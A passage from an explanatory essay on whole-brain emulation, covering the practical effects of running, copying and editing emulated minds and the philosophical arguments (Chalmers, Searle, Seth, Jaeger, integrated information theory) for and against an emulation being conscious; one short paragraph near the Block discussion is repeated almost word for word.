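| Experience needed to learn something | Years for many skills | The same amount, but possibly in less real time |

An emulation would escape the energy limit by using more energy rather than using it more efficiently. The supercomputer El Capitan might in principle have enough processing power and memory for a simple human emulation, but it draws about 30 megawatts, as much as 1.5 million brains.

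### Running faster

An emulation running at a thousand times normal speed would experience a year in 8.8 hours. A language that takes 1,000 hours to learn would take it one hour of real time, if its teacher and conversation partners ran just as fast.

It isn't obvious that computers could run a human emulation at this speed. A model that updates 10,000 times per second of brain time would have to update ten million times per second of real time, leaving a tenth of a microsecond for each update. Light travels 30 metres in that time, less than the length of a large computer hall. But the processors would not all have to exchange signals at every update. A spike that takes 5 milliseconds to cross a brain would have 5 microseconds to cross the machine, long enough for light to travel 1.5 kilometres.

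An emulation that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would still have to wait for the outside world. If a colleague took one second to answer, the emulation would wait nearly 17 subjective minutes. Suppose an emulated biologist has a project that used to take 40 weeks, of which 30 were reading, thinking and writing and 10 were waiting for cells to grow. The 30 weeks would shrink to five hours, but the cells would still take 10 weeks to grow, so she would finish in about a quarter of the time. A mathematician, who waits for very little, would gain far more.

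Whether speed counts as intelligence depends on the definition. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the agent and the environment take turns, and the agent can take any amount of time over each turn. An emulation running a thousand times faster would therefore have the same intelligence score, Υ. On tasks with a real deadline, the faster emulation would be more capable. In 1993, Vernor Vinge illustrated the limits of speed by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of experience.

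Running an emulation faster doesn't enlarge its working memory. A woman who tries to multiply 4,738 by 8,629 in her head loses track of the intermediate results, and an emulation of her running a thousand times faster would lose track of them too. It could write them down in a simulated notebook, as she could on paper, and notes and calculators would make up for much of this limitation.

Biases are harder to compensate for, because people often don't notice them. Some, like looking only once at each pair of apples, are probably shortcuts that are nearly optimal for a slow brain but would be flaws in an emulation on a fast computer. Once emulated, the woman would do better to look forty times, but she would still have the habit of looking once. She could learn to check her deliberate decisions more carefully, but the rapid judgements that happen before she is aware of them would be much harder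 to change.

### Copying and editing

Once an emulated surgeon has learned a new operation, the people running the emulation could copy her a thousand times, and each copy would know the operation without further training. If a task divides easily, the copies could work on different parts of it at the same time, which gets around a single mind's limit of one thought at a time.

A thousand copies of one person would be worse than a thousand different people at catching one another's mistakes. If each of 1,001 people with independent judgement has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will almost certainly be right. But if the 1,001 are new copies of one person who holds a false belief, nearly all of them will make the same mistake, and a vote will cancel only their random errors. The copies would differ more as they had different experiences, but nobody knows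 how to merge what two copies have learned into one mind, since their synapses would have changed in different ways.

Editing is the only one of these advantages that could improve the brain's design. Operators could strengthen some connections or add neurons to one region, run the changed copy for a simulated month, test it, and go back to the saved version if the copy got worse. No surgeon can do that with a living patient. A thousand such trials could run at once, which would be much faster than evolution. If the copies are conscious, though, each failed trial might also put a copy through a month of confusion or distress.

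The operators would still have to know what to change. If they had copied a brain without understanding it, they would not know which of its 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths to adjust to give it a larger working memory. Trial and error could find some improvements, especially in skills that are easy to test, but it would be less reliable for judgement or character. An edit that made an engineer better at algebra might also make her slightly less cautious, and years of her simulated life could pass before anyone noticed.

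## The argument that an emulated brain would be conscious

Whether the engineer's copy would experience those years, or only compute its way through them, depends on whether an emulation is conscious. The main argument that it would be comes from functionalism, the view that a mental state is what it is because of its causal role, whatever material fills that role:

1. What a system experiences depends on its causal organisation.
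2. A faithful emulation has the same causal organisation as the brain it copies.
3. So the emulation has the same experiences as the original.

People who think that only living tissue can be conscious reject the first premise. The second premise nearly repeats the definition of an emulation, but it leaves open what a computer must do to really have a brain's organisation.

### Organisation and behaviour

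In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defines a system's organisation by its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside input. The definition leaves out what the parts are made of. For the two neurons described earlier, a description of their organisation would include the fact that a spike from A raises B's voltage by a certain amount, but not that B's membrane is fatty.

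According to Chalmers's *principle of organisational invariance*, any system with the same organisation as a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experience. The two systems must also be in matching states, since identical twins have different experiences when one is awake and the other is asleep. The description of their organisation must be detailed enough to determine everything the systems are disposed to do. Chalmers thinks a neuron-by-neuron description of a brain is probably detailed enough.

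Organisational invariance requires more than matching behaviour. Block's conversation machine gives the same replies as a thoughtful person, but nothing inside it corresponds to her neurons. Anyone who thinks behaviour is enough for consciousness would have to call the machine conscious, but someone who accepts organisational invariance would not have to.

A simulation can preserve properties that depend only on organisation, but it loses those that depend on what a thing consists of. Chalmers argues that a simulated computer really is a computer, whereas a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. People often cite the rainstorm to argue that a simulated brain won't feel anything. Their argument assumes that consciousness, like wetness, depends on what a thing consists of, which is the point in dispute.

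Intuitions about strange cases don't settle the dispute either. Block imagined the population of China organised like a brain, with each person doing the job of a neuron. Most people find it bizarre that the crowd as a whole would feel something. But Chalmers says it seems just as bizarre that a mass of brain cells should feel something, even though it does.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

To get past this stand-off, Chalmers turns to gradual replacement, in which artificial parts take over from neurons one at a time. Suppose a man is watching a basketball game while a surgeon replaces each of his neurons with a silicon chip that responds exactly as the neuron would have. His brain's organisation stays the same throughout, so he cheers at the same moments and says the same things as he would have without the surgery.

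Suppose the final silicon brain has no experience. The man's experience must then have either vanished suddenly or faded over many replacements. If neither could happen, his experience must have remained.

Chalmers rejects sudden vanishing because it would mean that replacing a single neuron could end all of a person's conscious experience. He says that in every basic law of nature that we know of, one quantity depends continuously on another. The surgeon could also replace the crucial neuron piece by piece, and then replacing just a few molecules would have to end the experience.

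Chalmers tests the idea that experience fades by considering the man halfway through the replacement, whom he calls Joe. Perhaps Joe sees pale pink where he used to see bright red, and hears the crowd as a distant rumble. He still talks about the bright red shirts and complains about the noise. If belief depends on how a brain functions, he also believes what he says. Joe would be conscious, sane and attentive, but wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing. When people get drowsy, their experience fades too, but so do their abilities. Chalmers finds Joe's case so implausible that he concludes Joe's experience would stay the same through the last chip.

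The argument assumes that chips can do exactly what neurons do, that nature has no abrupt jumps of this kind, that beliefs depend on how the brain functions, and that rational people who are paying attention are mostly right about their own experience. Chalmers considers the conclusion plausible, not proven. He applies it only under the actual laws of nature, and he agrees that one can imagine, without contradiction, a silicon brain that has no experience.

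### Dancing qualia

If this argument works, the silicon brain has experiences, but they might differ from the man's. Perhaps it sees blue where he saw red. Philosophers call such felt qualities *qualia*, and Chalmers has a second argument that they would stay the same.

Suppose that a woman sees a red apple as red, but a silicon copy of her brain would see it as blue. If her brain were converted to silicon in ten equal stages, at least one stage would have to change the colour noticeably, because ten unnoticeable changes can't lead from red to blue. Suppose the chips for that stage are installed next to the neurons they would replace, with a switch between them. As someone flips the switch back and forth, the apple appears to her to change colour. But her brain's organisation is the same in both positions, so she doesn't gasp, comment or get distracted.

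Chalmers found this even harder to believe than fading. He added that the molecules in our brains change all the time without affecting what the cells do. If experience depended on such details, the colours we see might be changing right now without our noticing.

According to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), Chalmers has since come to regard the fading argument as the stronger one. *Let's dance! The equivocation in Chalmers' dancing qualia argument* (1998) claims that the dancing argument has a gap that nobody can close. One weak point is memory, because the woman can notice a change only by comparing the apple with how it looked a moment ago. If remembering a colour uses the same circuit as seeing it, the switch would change her memory too, and it would be less surprising that she noticed nothing.

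Doing the experiment would not settle the matter, because the chips do exactly what the neurons did, so the woman would report seeing the same red whether or not her experience changed. Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that these friends and relatives are conscious. He is probably right about what people would believe, but they would believe it just as firmly if their friends' experience had faded.

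### Being wrong about one's own experience

John Searle accepted that experience might fade as chips replaced a patient's neurons, but he thought the patient would know it. In his version, a man going blind during the replacement wants to cry out that he can't see, but hears his own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replies that no part of the man's brain could account for his horror. His remaining neurons are doing what they would have done if he were enjoying himself, and Searle would be unlikely to attribute the horror to the chips.

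Another objection is based on people with Anton syndrome, who are blind because of brain damage but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works perfectly. In a reply that Mogensen discusses, Block says that Joe's ability to observe his own experience has failed completely, which sounds like an impairment. Anyone who calls Joe healthy because his organisation is unchanged is assuming that only organisation matters.

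Block has a point, because the evidence that rational people judge their experience correctly comes from people whose brains consist entirely of neurons, and is mostly what those people report. We can learn little from it about whether reports would stay accurate if the brain's material changed but its organisation did not.

The evidence for that rule also consists mostly of those people's reports. We can learn little from it about whether reports would remain accurate if the material changed but the organisation stayed the same.

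### Mogensen's way between vanishing and fading

Mogensen tries to avoid both of the outcomes that Chalmers finds implausible. If admirers of a bronze statue of Aristotle replaced its metal with gold, a speck at a time, at some point there would be no fact of the matter about whether it was still a bronze, but it would never become a bronze of somebody else. Similarly, if an experience is a brain-wide pattern of activity in living tissue, then as chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same but it becomes unclear whether it still counts as brain activity. Halfway through, it is indeterminate whether Joe has his original, vivid experience, but he definitely has no other, so he never sees pale pink and mistakes it for bright red.

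This works only if consciousness can have borderline cases, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. It also requires holism, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only as parts of the whole. Without holism, replacing only Joe's visual neurons might leave him blind but convinced that he could see, while he still heard normally.

Chalmers broadly accepts holism, so he can't easily object to that part of the argument. Some researchers reject holism because they think local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. But people might be unable to report such activity, in which case they could be wrong about their experience even with a healthy brain.

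Mogensen also defends the idea that an experience could vanish suddenly. If someone writes a sentence about a person's bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow until there is no sentence left. Similarly, the physical basis of an experience might weaken while the experience stays vivid until it stops.

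These replies show that someone who thinks consciousness requires a brain can accept the replacement story without contradiction, but they don't give a reason to think that tissue matters. Oddly, they also imply that whether Joe has a headache could be unclear for the same reason that it is unclear whether a half-gold statue is a bronze.

### Whether an exact replacement is possible

Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, whom Mogensen cites, have raised the possibility that only neurons and other brain cells could have a brain's fine-grained organisation. A chip might have to be an actual neuron to handle hormones, drugs and neuropeptides, as well as spikes, the way a neuron does.

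Chalmers answers that his principle would hold even if silicon couldn't share a brain's organisation, because the principle covers only systems that do. But the second premise of the argument would then be false, so the argument couldn't assure anyone who wants to be uploaded that the upload would be conscious.

An emulation has an easier task than a chip in a living brain, because it does not have to exchange chemicals with real cells. It can represent a drifting neuropeptide as a number, as long as that number affects the other numbers in the simulation in the right way. But the emulation will still be inexact, and Chalmers's argument covers only exact equivalents.

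*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* extends the argument to inexact copies by assuming that the difference in experience between a brain and its copy is never more than a fixed multiple of the difference in their organisation. Under this assumption, a copy with a small enough error has nearly the same experience as the brain. Nobody knows how to measure either difference, and the assumption could fail near a threshold. A small change in the dose of an anaesthetic can determine whether a patient is awake, and a small error in an emulation might likewise determine whether it is conscious.

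### From chips in a skull to a program on a computer

Chips that replace neurons act on one another directly, as neurons do. In an ordinary computer, the numbers that represent two neurons are stored in memory and don't affect each other directly. A processor reads one, calculates, and changes the other, then moves on to the next pair. So even if the man with the silicon brain is conscious, a brain emulation running on an ordinary computer might not be.

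Chalmers extends his series to cover this case. He imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who does its job. These workers then take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until a single worker does everything. If the marks on paper still depend on one another as the neurons did, he thinks the whole system would have the same experiences as the original brain. The worker would not have them, because she only carries each mark's effects to the others. The worker corresponds to a computer's processor, and the paper to its memory.

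The result is hard to believe, partly because the work would be so slow. At one operation per second, the worker would need about three billion years to perform the roughly 10¹⁷ operations needed to emulate a human brain for one second. Chalmers admits that the switching experiment can't be run directly when the speeds differ greatly, since slow parts can't work alongside fast ones. He replies that it would be arbitrary for speed alone to change an experience, and that the original could be slowed to match.

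The replacement argument may also imply that Block's machine is conscious. The surgeon could install larger and larger lookup tables instead of chips, ending with Block's machine, and the man would say the same things throughout. Suppose that only his visual areas have been replaced by tables. If he no longer experiences colour, he is badly wrong about his own experience, which Chalmers considers implausible. If he still does, the organisation inside those areas didn't matter. Functionalists who deny that Block's machine is conscious have to say which of these is true.

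### The complaint that any system runs any program

Another objection is that whether a system is running a program may not be a physical fact about it. For example, a rock might pass through four physical states as it warms, while a program passes through the states P, Q, P and R. If we label the rock's first and third states P, its second Q and its fourth R, the rock appears to have run the program. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, under a suitable mapping, every ordinary physical system carries out every simple computation of this kind. If running the right program were enough for consciousness, then either rocks would be conscious or consciousness would depend on how somebody chose to label physical states.

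Functionalists usually reply that the labels fit only what the rock happened to do, while a program also determines what would have happened with different input. If the program goes to state S when a key is pressed, a computer running it would have gone to S had someone pressed the key. Nothing ensures that the rock would have done the equivalent. Scott Aaronson makes the related point that anyone who reads chess moves into a waterfall has to compute the moves themselves to work out the labels.

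Curtis-Trudel (2024) argues in *Computation in Context* that even if every system runs every program, computation need not be a trivial notion, because the context determines which description is relevant. That may be enough for computer science, but it helps less with consciousness, since whether something is in pain shouldn't depend on how anyone finds it useful to describe it. Coelho Mollo argues in *Against computational perspectivalism* that physical computation doesn't depend on an observer's perspective.

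### Intrinsic computational functionalism

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept the objection that labels depend on an observer. Someone can read the same sequence of voltages as Beethoven's Fifth or as stock-market prices, and nothing in the voltages makes either reading correct. But whether a voltage opens the next transistor doesn't depend on anyone's reading. They argue that if consciousness is computational, it must depend on facts like this one.

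They require the relevant structure to stay the same when someone renames the system's variables without changing how they behave. They also require it to consist of parts that constrain one another, so that changing one part has characteristic effects on the rest.

A Hopfield network like the one described earlier meets both requirements. If a few of its units are flipped, it returns to the stored pattern, but if enough are flipped, it settles into another. A metal strip that bends when heated does not meet both requirements, because it has only one variable at the level that explains its bending. Ma and Kanai don't think the Hopfield network is conscious. Their requirements rule systems out, and a theory of consciousness is needed to determine which of the remaining systems have experiences.

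A critic could reply that this account still depends on an observer, because researchers choose which variables to measure and what to interfere with. Ma and Kanai admit that researchers make these choices, but point out that the choices can be wrong. If someone divides a brain into the wrong parts, stimulating those parts won't have the predicted effects, whereas calling a voltage "Beethoven" predicts nothing that an experiment could show to be false.

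For an emulation, this means that the stored numbers must physically cause what happens next in the model. If an engineer raises the number for neuron B's voltage above its threshold, B should spike in the model, and the simulated cells it connects to should respond as the real ones would if someone stimulated the real B. The emulation must also include any parts of the body or surroundings that belong to the conscious system's organisation.

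### Which simulations would fail

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* illustrates the difference with a system of two variables, *x* and *y*, each of which is 0 or 1. With input *u*, they change by the rule

*x(t+1) = y(t)*, *y(t+1) = x(t) ⊕ u(t)*,

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is *x*. Start both variables at 0, give one input of 1 and then only zeros, and the output is 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

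A recording of that output looks the same as the real system's output until someone interferes. Suppose that at the first 1 in the output, when *y* is 0, an experimenter sets *y* to 1. The real system then outputs 1 at every later step, but the recording doesn't change. A table that lists the right output for every possible series of inputs can respond correctly to new inputs, unlike the recording, but it has no *y* for the experimenter to change.

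An "unfolded" network, a subtler case, replaces the loop with a long chain in which separate parts stand for *y* at step 1, *y* at step 2 and so on, each used once. It gives the right output for any input, up to the length of the chain. An experimenter can hold *y* at 1 in the original by fixing one part, but in the chain she has to fix a new part for every step, so the paper treats the two as different structures. If consciousness requires lasting feedback loops, the chain is not conscious.

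Applied to brains, these requirements exclude a film of neural activity, a connectome file on a disk, and Block's machine. They also exclude a film with a complete emulation on standby in case anything unexpected happens. Tim Maudlin raised a similar puzzle in 1989 about why machinery that does nothing should make a difference to what the system experiences now. According to the paper, it makes no difference, because only parts that help to produce the present state count. That answer needs care, since an emulation might save time by skipping every synapse that isn't receiving a spike, and those silent synapses presumably still belong to the brain's organisation.

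The paper leaves open whether an ordinary computer running an emulation would qualify. Many simulation programs write each new state to a different part of memory from the old one, so no single memory cell holds B's voltage throughout. Anyone who says that B's voltage persists as a variable in the program even though it moves has to explain why the successive parts of the unfolded chain don't also count as one *y*. But if the voltage has to stay in one memory cell, a programmer could switch a mind on or off by choosing where to store the numbers, which would be strange.

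What the paper calls the grain-selection problem underlies this. A single machine has different structures at the levels of transistors, memory cells and simulated neurons, and all of them may meet the requirements. The paper allows that a system might be conscious at more than one level. Supporters of integrated information theory say that only one level can count, which is one reason they deny that a simulated brain would be conscious.

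The paper also proves that a system with the same relevant structure as a conscious brain has the same experiences, if experience depends on that structure. It acknowledges that this follows almost directly from the definitions. So the two papers make the second premise of the functionalist argument much more precise, but they offer little new support for the first.

### Global workspace and higher-order theories

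Scientific theories of consciousness try to identify which parts of the brain's organisation matter. According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed and Stanislas Dehaene and others developed, information becomes conscious when attention selects it over competing information and the brain broadcasts it widely, so that many specialised systems, such as those for memory, speech and planning, can use it at once.

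An emulation that reproduced this competition and broadcasting would be conscious on the theory's functionalist reading. Mogensen quotes Dehaene as saying of simulations of the relevant brain architecture that he sees "no reason why they would not lead to an artificial consciousness". Since the theory concerns how large systems exchange signals, a fairly coarse emulation might be enough. A model of the visual system alone would not be enough, because it would have no other systems to broadcast to. A whole-brain model might also fail if a bias in its synapses kept signals from spreading widely. It might then react to a face without consciously seeing it, much as people respond to images shown too briefly to report.

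Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the person also represents herself as being in it. On this view, a perception of red that she did not represent herself as having could guide her hand but would not be conscious.

A complete and accurate emulation would include whatever circuits do this monitoring, so a functionalist would consider it conscious too. A flawed one might lose the monitoring but keep most of its other abilities. It could pull a simulated hand away from a flame without any conscious pain. One test would be how well the copy's confidence matches its accuracy. If the original knew when she was guessing about a dim shape, the copy should too.

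Researchers could test for both kinds of organisation more easily in an emulation than in a living brain, because they could change any variable and record all the others. For example, they could block the broadcast of a sound and see whether the copy could still remember or talk about it. But passing such tests would show only that the copy had the organisation. Someone can accept that the brain's workspace makes people conscious and still think that a workspace has to be made of neurons to do so, as in the biological theory that Mogensen describes.

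## The arguments that an emulated brain would not be conscious

People who think an emulated brain would not be conscious mainly argue that a program has no meaning of its own, that a mind needs a living body, that a computer has the wrong physical structure, or that consciousness depends on quantum events. The first three claims could be true even if the emulation behaved exactly like the original person.

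### Searle's Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself in a locked room with piles of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in, going only by their shapes. With good enough rules, his answers look just like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. His argument has three premises:

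1. A program consists only of rules for handling symbols by their shape.
2. Thoughts have meaning. A thought about a hamburger is about a hamburger.
3. Rules about shapes are not enough to give symbols meaning.
4. So no system understands anything merely because it runs a program.

Searle was writing about understanding, but he thought that the same reasoning applied to pain and love.

Many people reply that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, he argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

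In his answer, Searle assumes that he would understand Chinese if something inside him did. This kind of reasoning fails for computers. A laptop can emulate a 1980s games console, and the emulated console can play games that the laptop's operating system can't, even though the emulated console is entirely inside the laptop. Similarly, a second mind might run on Searle's memory without Searle understanding any of its thoughts.

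It is hard to trust anyone's intuition about this case, including the intuition that the idea is absurd. To run a brain emulation in his head, Searle would have to memorise about 0.9 petabytes for the slow state alone, which is over four million times Landauer's estimate of what a person learns in a lifetime.

### The water pipes

One reply that Searle considered supposes that the program simulates the firing of neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle found this odd coming from supporters of artificial intelligence, since they had hoped to explain the mind without studying the brain. He then imagined the man operating water pipes instead of handling symbols, with each connection in the pipes corresponding to a synapse. The man looks up which valves to turn, and after he has turned them all, the Chinese answer comes out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.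 In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of firing but leaves out the brain's causal power to produce mental states.

In Searle's water-pipe example, the man consults a book and turns every valve himself, so the water in one pipe never controls the water in another. If the flow in each pipe instead opened and closed the next valves directly, as spikes in one neuron affect the next, the pipes would have something like the brain's causal organisation. Someone who still says that the pipes understand nothing is rejecting functionalism, but the example no longer gives a separate reason to reject it.

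Searle also considered putting the computer in a robot with a camera and moving limbs. He replied that the man inside would only receive more symbols and send out others, without knowing that some came from a camera and some moved an arm. A simulated body would not change his conclusion either.

Searle wrote that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think, and that perhaps other chemistry could produce a mind too. He compared the latter possibility to photosynthesis without chlorophyll. But chemists can test whether an artificial leaf makes sugar, and nobody has a comparable test for experience. Searle also never identified which causal powers a system needs to have a mind, so an engineer can't learn from his argument what to add to an emulation.

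### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle also argued that expecting a simulated mind to be a mind is as strange as expecting a simulated rainstorm to make anything wet.

Simulated sums and games of chess are real sums and games, just as the simulated computer in Chalmers's reply is a real computer, because we can define them without mentioning any material. We can't define milk, one of Searle's other examples, that way because milk has to feed a baby.

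Planning and remembering are mostly like arithmetic, in that simulating them produces a real result, so it is easier to accept that an emulation would be intelligent than that it would be conscious. Pain is harder to classify. It makes people pull away, pay attention and avoid the same thing in future, and an emulation could reproduce all of these effects. People disagree about whether there is anything more to pain, and the comparison with a simulated storm, which gets nothing wet, can't settle the question.

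*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* concludes that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious must identify a structure it lacks. A critic could fairly reply that functionalists have a burden of proof too, since every system we know to be conscious is a living animal. But it is reasonable to ask what the simulation lacks, and biological naturalists have tried to answer.

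### Bodies that have to stay alive

Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on causal powers of living or biological matter that a program does not supply. A simple version of the argument goes like this:

1. Consciousness depends on some condition that only living systems meet.
2. A computer running an emulation is not alive.
3. So the emulation is not conscious.

The first premise needs an account of which condition of life is necessary for consciousness and why. All known conscious systems are alive, but they also all contain carbon and evolved on Earth, and a feature they share need not be necessary for consciousness.

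In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a version of this view as plausible but unproven. He starts from the idea that brains constantly predict their sensory signals, including signals from inside the body. These predictions help keep temperature, blood chemistry and heart rate within the limits the animal needs to survive. Seth holds that emotions and the basic feeling of being alive are part of how the brain perceives and controls the state of its body. He traces this need for regulation down to single cells, which must keep renewing themselves to stay alive.

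A simulated body could supply much of what this account describes. When its simulated blood sugar fell, the emulation would act hungry, look for simulated food and behave as if it felt better after eating. If consciousness requires only such loops of prediction and control, an emulation with a good enough simulated body would have them. Biological naturalism would then amount to functionalism about a system that includes the body.

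But if consciousness requires that the system's own survival be at stake, a simulated body is not enough. When simulated blood sugar falls to zero, a number in memory changes and the processors keep running. Engineers could make the computer delete the emulation whenever its simulated body died, but they could remove that rule as easily as they added it.

People can lose many bodily signals without losing consciousness. Some patients with continuous-flow heart pumps have almost no pulse, and people whose spinal cords are severed at the neck feel little from most of their bodies. An emulation therefore probably would not need every signal from a real body to be conscious. But these patients still have living cells, and their brains still receive other signals from their organs, so their cases are not evidence against Seth's stronger claim.

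### Jaeger's cells that make themselves

The biologist Johannes Jaeger proposes a more specific condition, which he calls *organisational closure*, in *The Cyborg Myth*, an essay based on a talk he gave in February 2026. He argues that a living cell makes the machinery that keeps it going. Enzymes, which are folded proteins, help build the chains that become new proteins. These chains fold correctly only if the acidity and chemical concentrations inside the cell are right. Keeping them right requires a membrane with pumps, and the pumps are folded proteins too. The cell takes in food from outside, but it provides everything that controls these processes itself.

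A computer lacks organisational closure because its chips come from a factory and its programs can't rebuild them. Giving the computer control of the factory would not provide closure, because someone would still have to supply the factory's machines. Jaeger thinks putting the software in a robot would not be enough either.

Simulated chemistry would not meet Jaeger's condition, however detailed. A level 7 emulation on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale could track the enzymes and proteins in every cell, but the simulated enzymes would make only simulated proteins, while the real chips kept wearing out. Jaeger allows that minds could exist in very different chemistries, though he thinks today's metal and silicon technology is probably too rigid.

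He is right that computers don't make themselves, but the essay gives little reason to think that experience requires a system that makes itself. Liver cells have this kind of organisational closure, and hardly anyone thinks that a liver has experiences. Something else must explain why a brain is conscious and a liver is not, and an obvious candidate is the way neurons signal to one another, which an emulation copies. Anaesthesia supports this, because a patient's neurons stay alive and keep maintaining themselves while her experience stops.

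Closure could still be necessary as well. Drugs can block most protein production in an animal's brain for a couple of hours without making the animal unconscious, which suggests that experience doesn't depend on new proteins from moment to moment. But existing proteins last much longer than that, so Jaeger could reply that the drug only interrupts the process without ending it.

Jaeger takes another argument from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. He says that because a cell's processes depend on one another for their existence, nobody can list in advance all the states a cell might reach, so no simulation can capture everything it might do. He accepts that simulations can reproduce some of a cell's behaviour. Mutual dependence alone does not prevent simulation, since a computer can update the fast and slow parts of the brain's state vector together even though they depend on each other.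 In 2022 Zane Thornburg, Zaida Luthey-Schulten and colleagues simulated the metabolism, gene activity and protein production of a bacterium with only 493 genes.

If Jaeger is right about the long run, an emulation might gradually lose the ability to develop as a living person could. That would be a serious inaccuracy, but it would not show that the emulation felt nothing soon after it started running.

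Wang (2026) also argues that consciousness can't be separated from its physical conditions, drawing on Geoffrey Hinton's idea of *mortal computation*, in which what a machine has learned depends on the quirks of its own hardware and is lost when the hardware fails. For example, if a chip has learned to work around its own manufacturing flaws, its settings may not work on a chip with different flaws. Wang concludes that copying a mind's abstract structure cannot reconstruct its consciousness. But a brain emulation would try to copy the brain's quirks too, and a simulation of the first chip that included its flaws would behave just as the chip does. Mortal computation therefore makes copying harder, but it doesn't explain why an accurate copy would lack experience.

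### Computation as an abstraction

Jaeger accuses functionalists of mistaking a map for the territory, which he calls the abstraction fallacy. Alexander Lerchner uses the same name in his 2026 paper *The Abstraction Fallacy*, where he argues roughly as follows:

1. The voltages in a chip vary continuously. They count as zeros and ones only because someone has chosen to group them that way.
2. Experience does not depend on anyone's choice of how to group physical states.
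3. So computation cannot be what produces experience.

Ma and Kanai argue that a voltage opens the next transistor no matter how anyone interprets it, and their argument applies here too. Neurons also group voltages, since a neuron spikes only when its voltage reaches a threshold. If grouping voltages always depended on an observer, the brain's spikes would too.

Lerchner concludes only that a program cannot make an artificial system conscious, and he allows that the system's physical makeup could. A woman deciding whether to upload herself would want to know whether the machine will feel anything, and would care much less whether its program or its chips were responsible.

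Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru take a more moderate position in their 2025 paper *On biological and artificial consciousness*. They accept that brains compute, but think this computation can't be separated from the brain's material. Spikes interact with continuously changing chemistry and electric fields, large and small scales affect each other, and energy limits shape the whole process. If they are right about the scales, the brain lacks the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom need. A practical emulation would then fail to behave like the original, which testers could detect without measuring consciousness.

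A 2009 article in The New Atlantis raised the question of which physical properties of the brain a simulation of the mind could leave out. Researchers can test whether a property matters to behaviour by leaving it out and seeing whether the behaviour changes. This test doesn't work for experience, because a simulation that had lost its experience might still report having it.

### What integrated information theory measures

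Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, gives a precise account of what a software emulation would lack. Under IIT, consciousness doesn't require living tissue. The theory's supporters start from properties that they think every experience has: it exists for its subject, is specific, is unified, has definite limits and has a structure. To illustrate unity, Tononi and Koch (2014) point out in *Consciousness* that when you see the word HONEYMOON, you don't have one experience of HONEY and a separate one of MOON.

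They then look for physical systems with matching properties. What counts is how a system's parts affect one another, not how the system behaves towards the outside world. The argument about emulation is:

1. A system is conscious only to the extent that its physical parts affect one another as a whole that nobody can divide without loss.
2. The parts of a conventional computer hardly form such a whole, whatever program it runs.
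3. So an emulation on a conventional computer has next to no experience.

Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, describe how the calculation works. Simplified, it has five steps:

1. Put the system's units in every possible state and record the probability of each state that could follow.
2. Work out how much the system's present state specifies about its own past and future.
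3. Divide the system where the division makes the least difference. The loss is called *φₛ* (phi).
4. Compare overlapping groups of units. The group with the highest *φₛ* is a "complex", and only complexes are conscious.
5. Work out the causes and effects that each part of the complex specifies, and how they overlap. Adding up their values gives *Φ* (capital phi), the amount of consciousness.

### Why a computer scores low whatever its program

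A toy system shows how two machines can do the same job but differ in integration, although it leaves out most of the full calculation. Units A and B can each be on or off, and they swap states at every tick. If a coin toss replaces either connection, one unit's next state becomes unpredictable. Any division of the pair therefore loses at least one bit of information, so the two units form a whole.

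A simple computer can simulate this pair using two memory cells, *a* and *b*, and a spare cell, *s*. Its program repeats three instructions:

1. Copy *a* into *s*.
2. Copy *b* into *a*.
3. Copy *s* into *b*.

After every third step, *a* and *b* have swapped, just as A and B did. But at each step, one cell only keeps its own value, so cutting it off from the other cells makes no difference. This cell is *b* in the first step, *s* in the second and *a* in the third. The computer also needs a counter to select the next instruction. The counter affects the cells, but they don't affect it, so including it does not turn the system into a whole.

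Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied integrated information theory to pairs of small systems made of on-off units. In each pair, one system was a basic stored-program computer that simulated the other exactly. By the theory's measures, the two did not have the same experience, whatever the simulated system did. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, and possibly even our neurons, without having our experience.

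The program makes so little difference because loading it changes the values in memory but not the wiring between the physical parts. Tononi and Koch expect a computer running a perfect brain simulation to break up into many small complexes with very low *Φ*, because each of its components connects directly to only a few others, whereas a neuron in the cortex receives input from thousands.

IIT allows larger units and longer ticks, so one could defend the emulation by treating three steps of the toy computer as a single tick. The cells *a* and *b* would then swap at every tick, just like A and B. But Marshall and colleagues require each larger unit to be integrated in its own right, so that grouping parts that aren't unified can't produce a system that counts as unified.

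### Why other hardware could score higher

Neuromorphic hardware imitates the brain's physical layout. In its purest form, each neuron has its own circuit, which acts directly on the circuits it connects to. Such a machine could run the same model as a conventional computer but have a far higher *Φ*. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense that we are if it met all the requirements of integrated information theory and had a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's.

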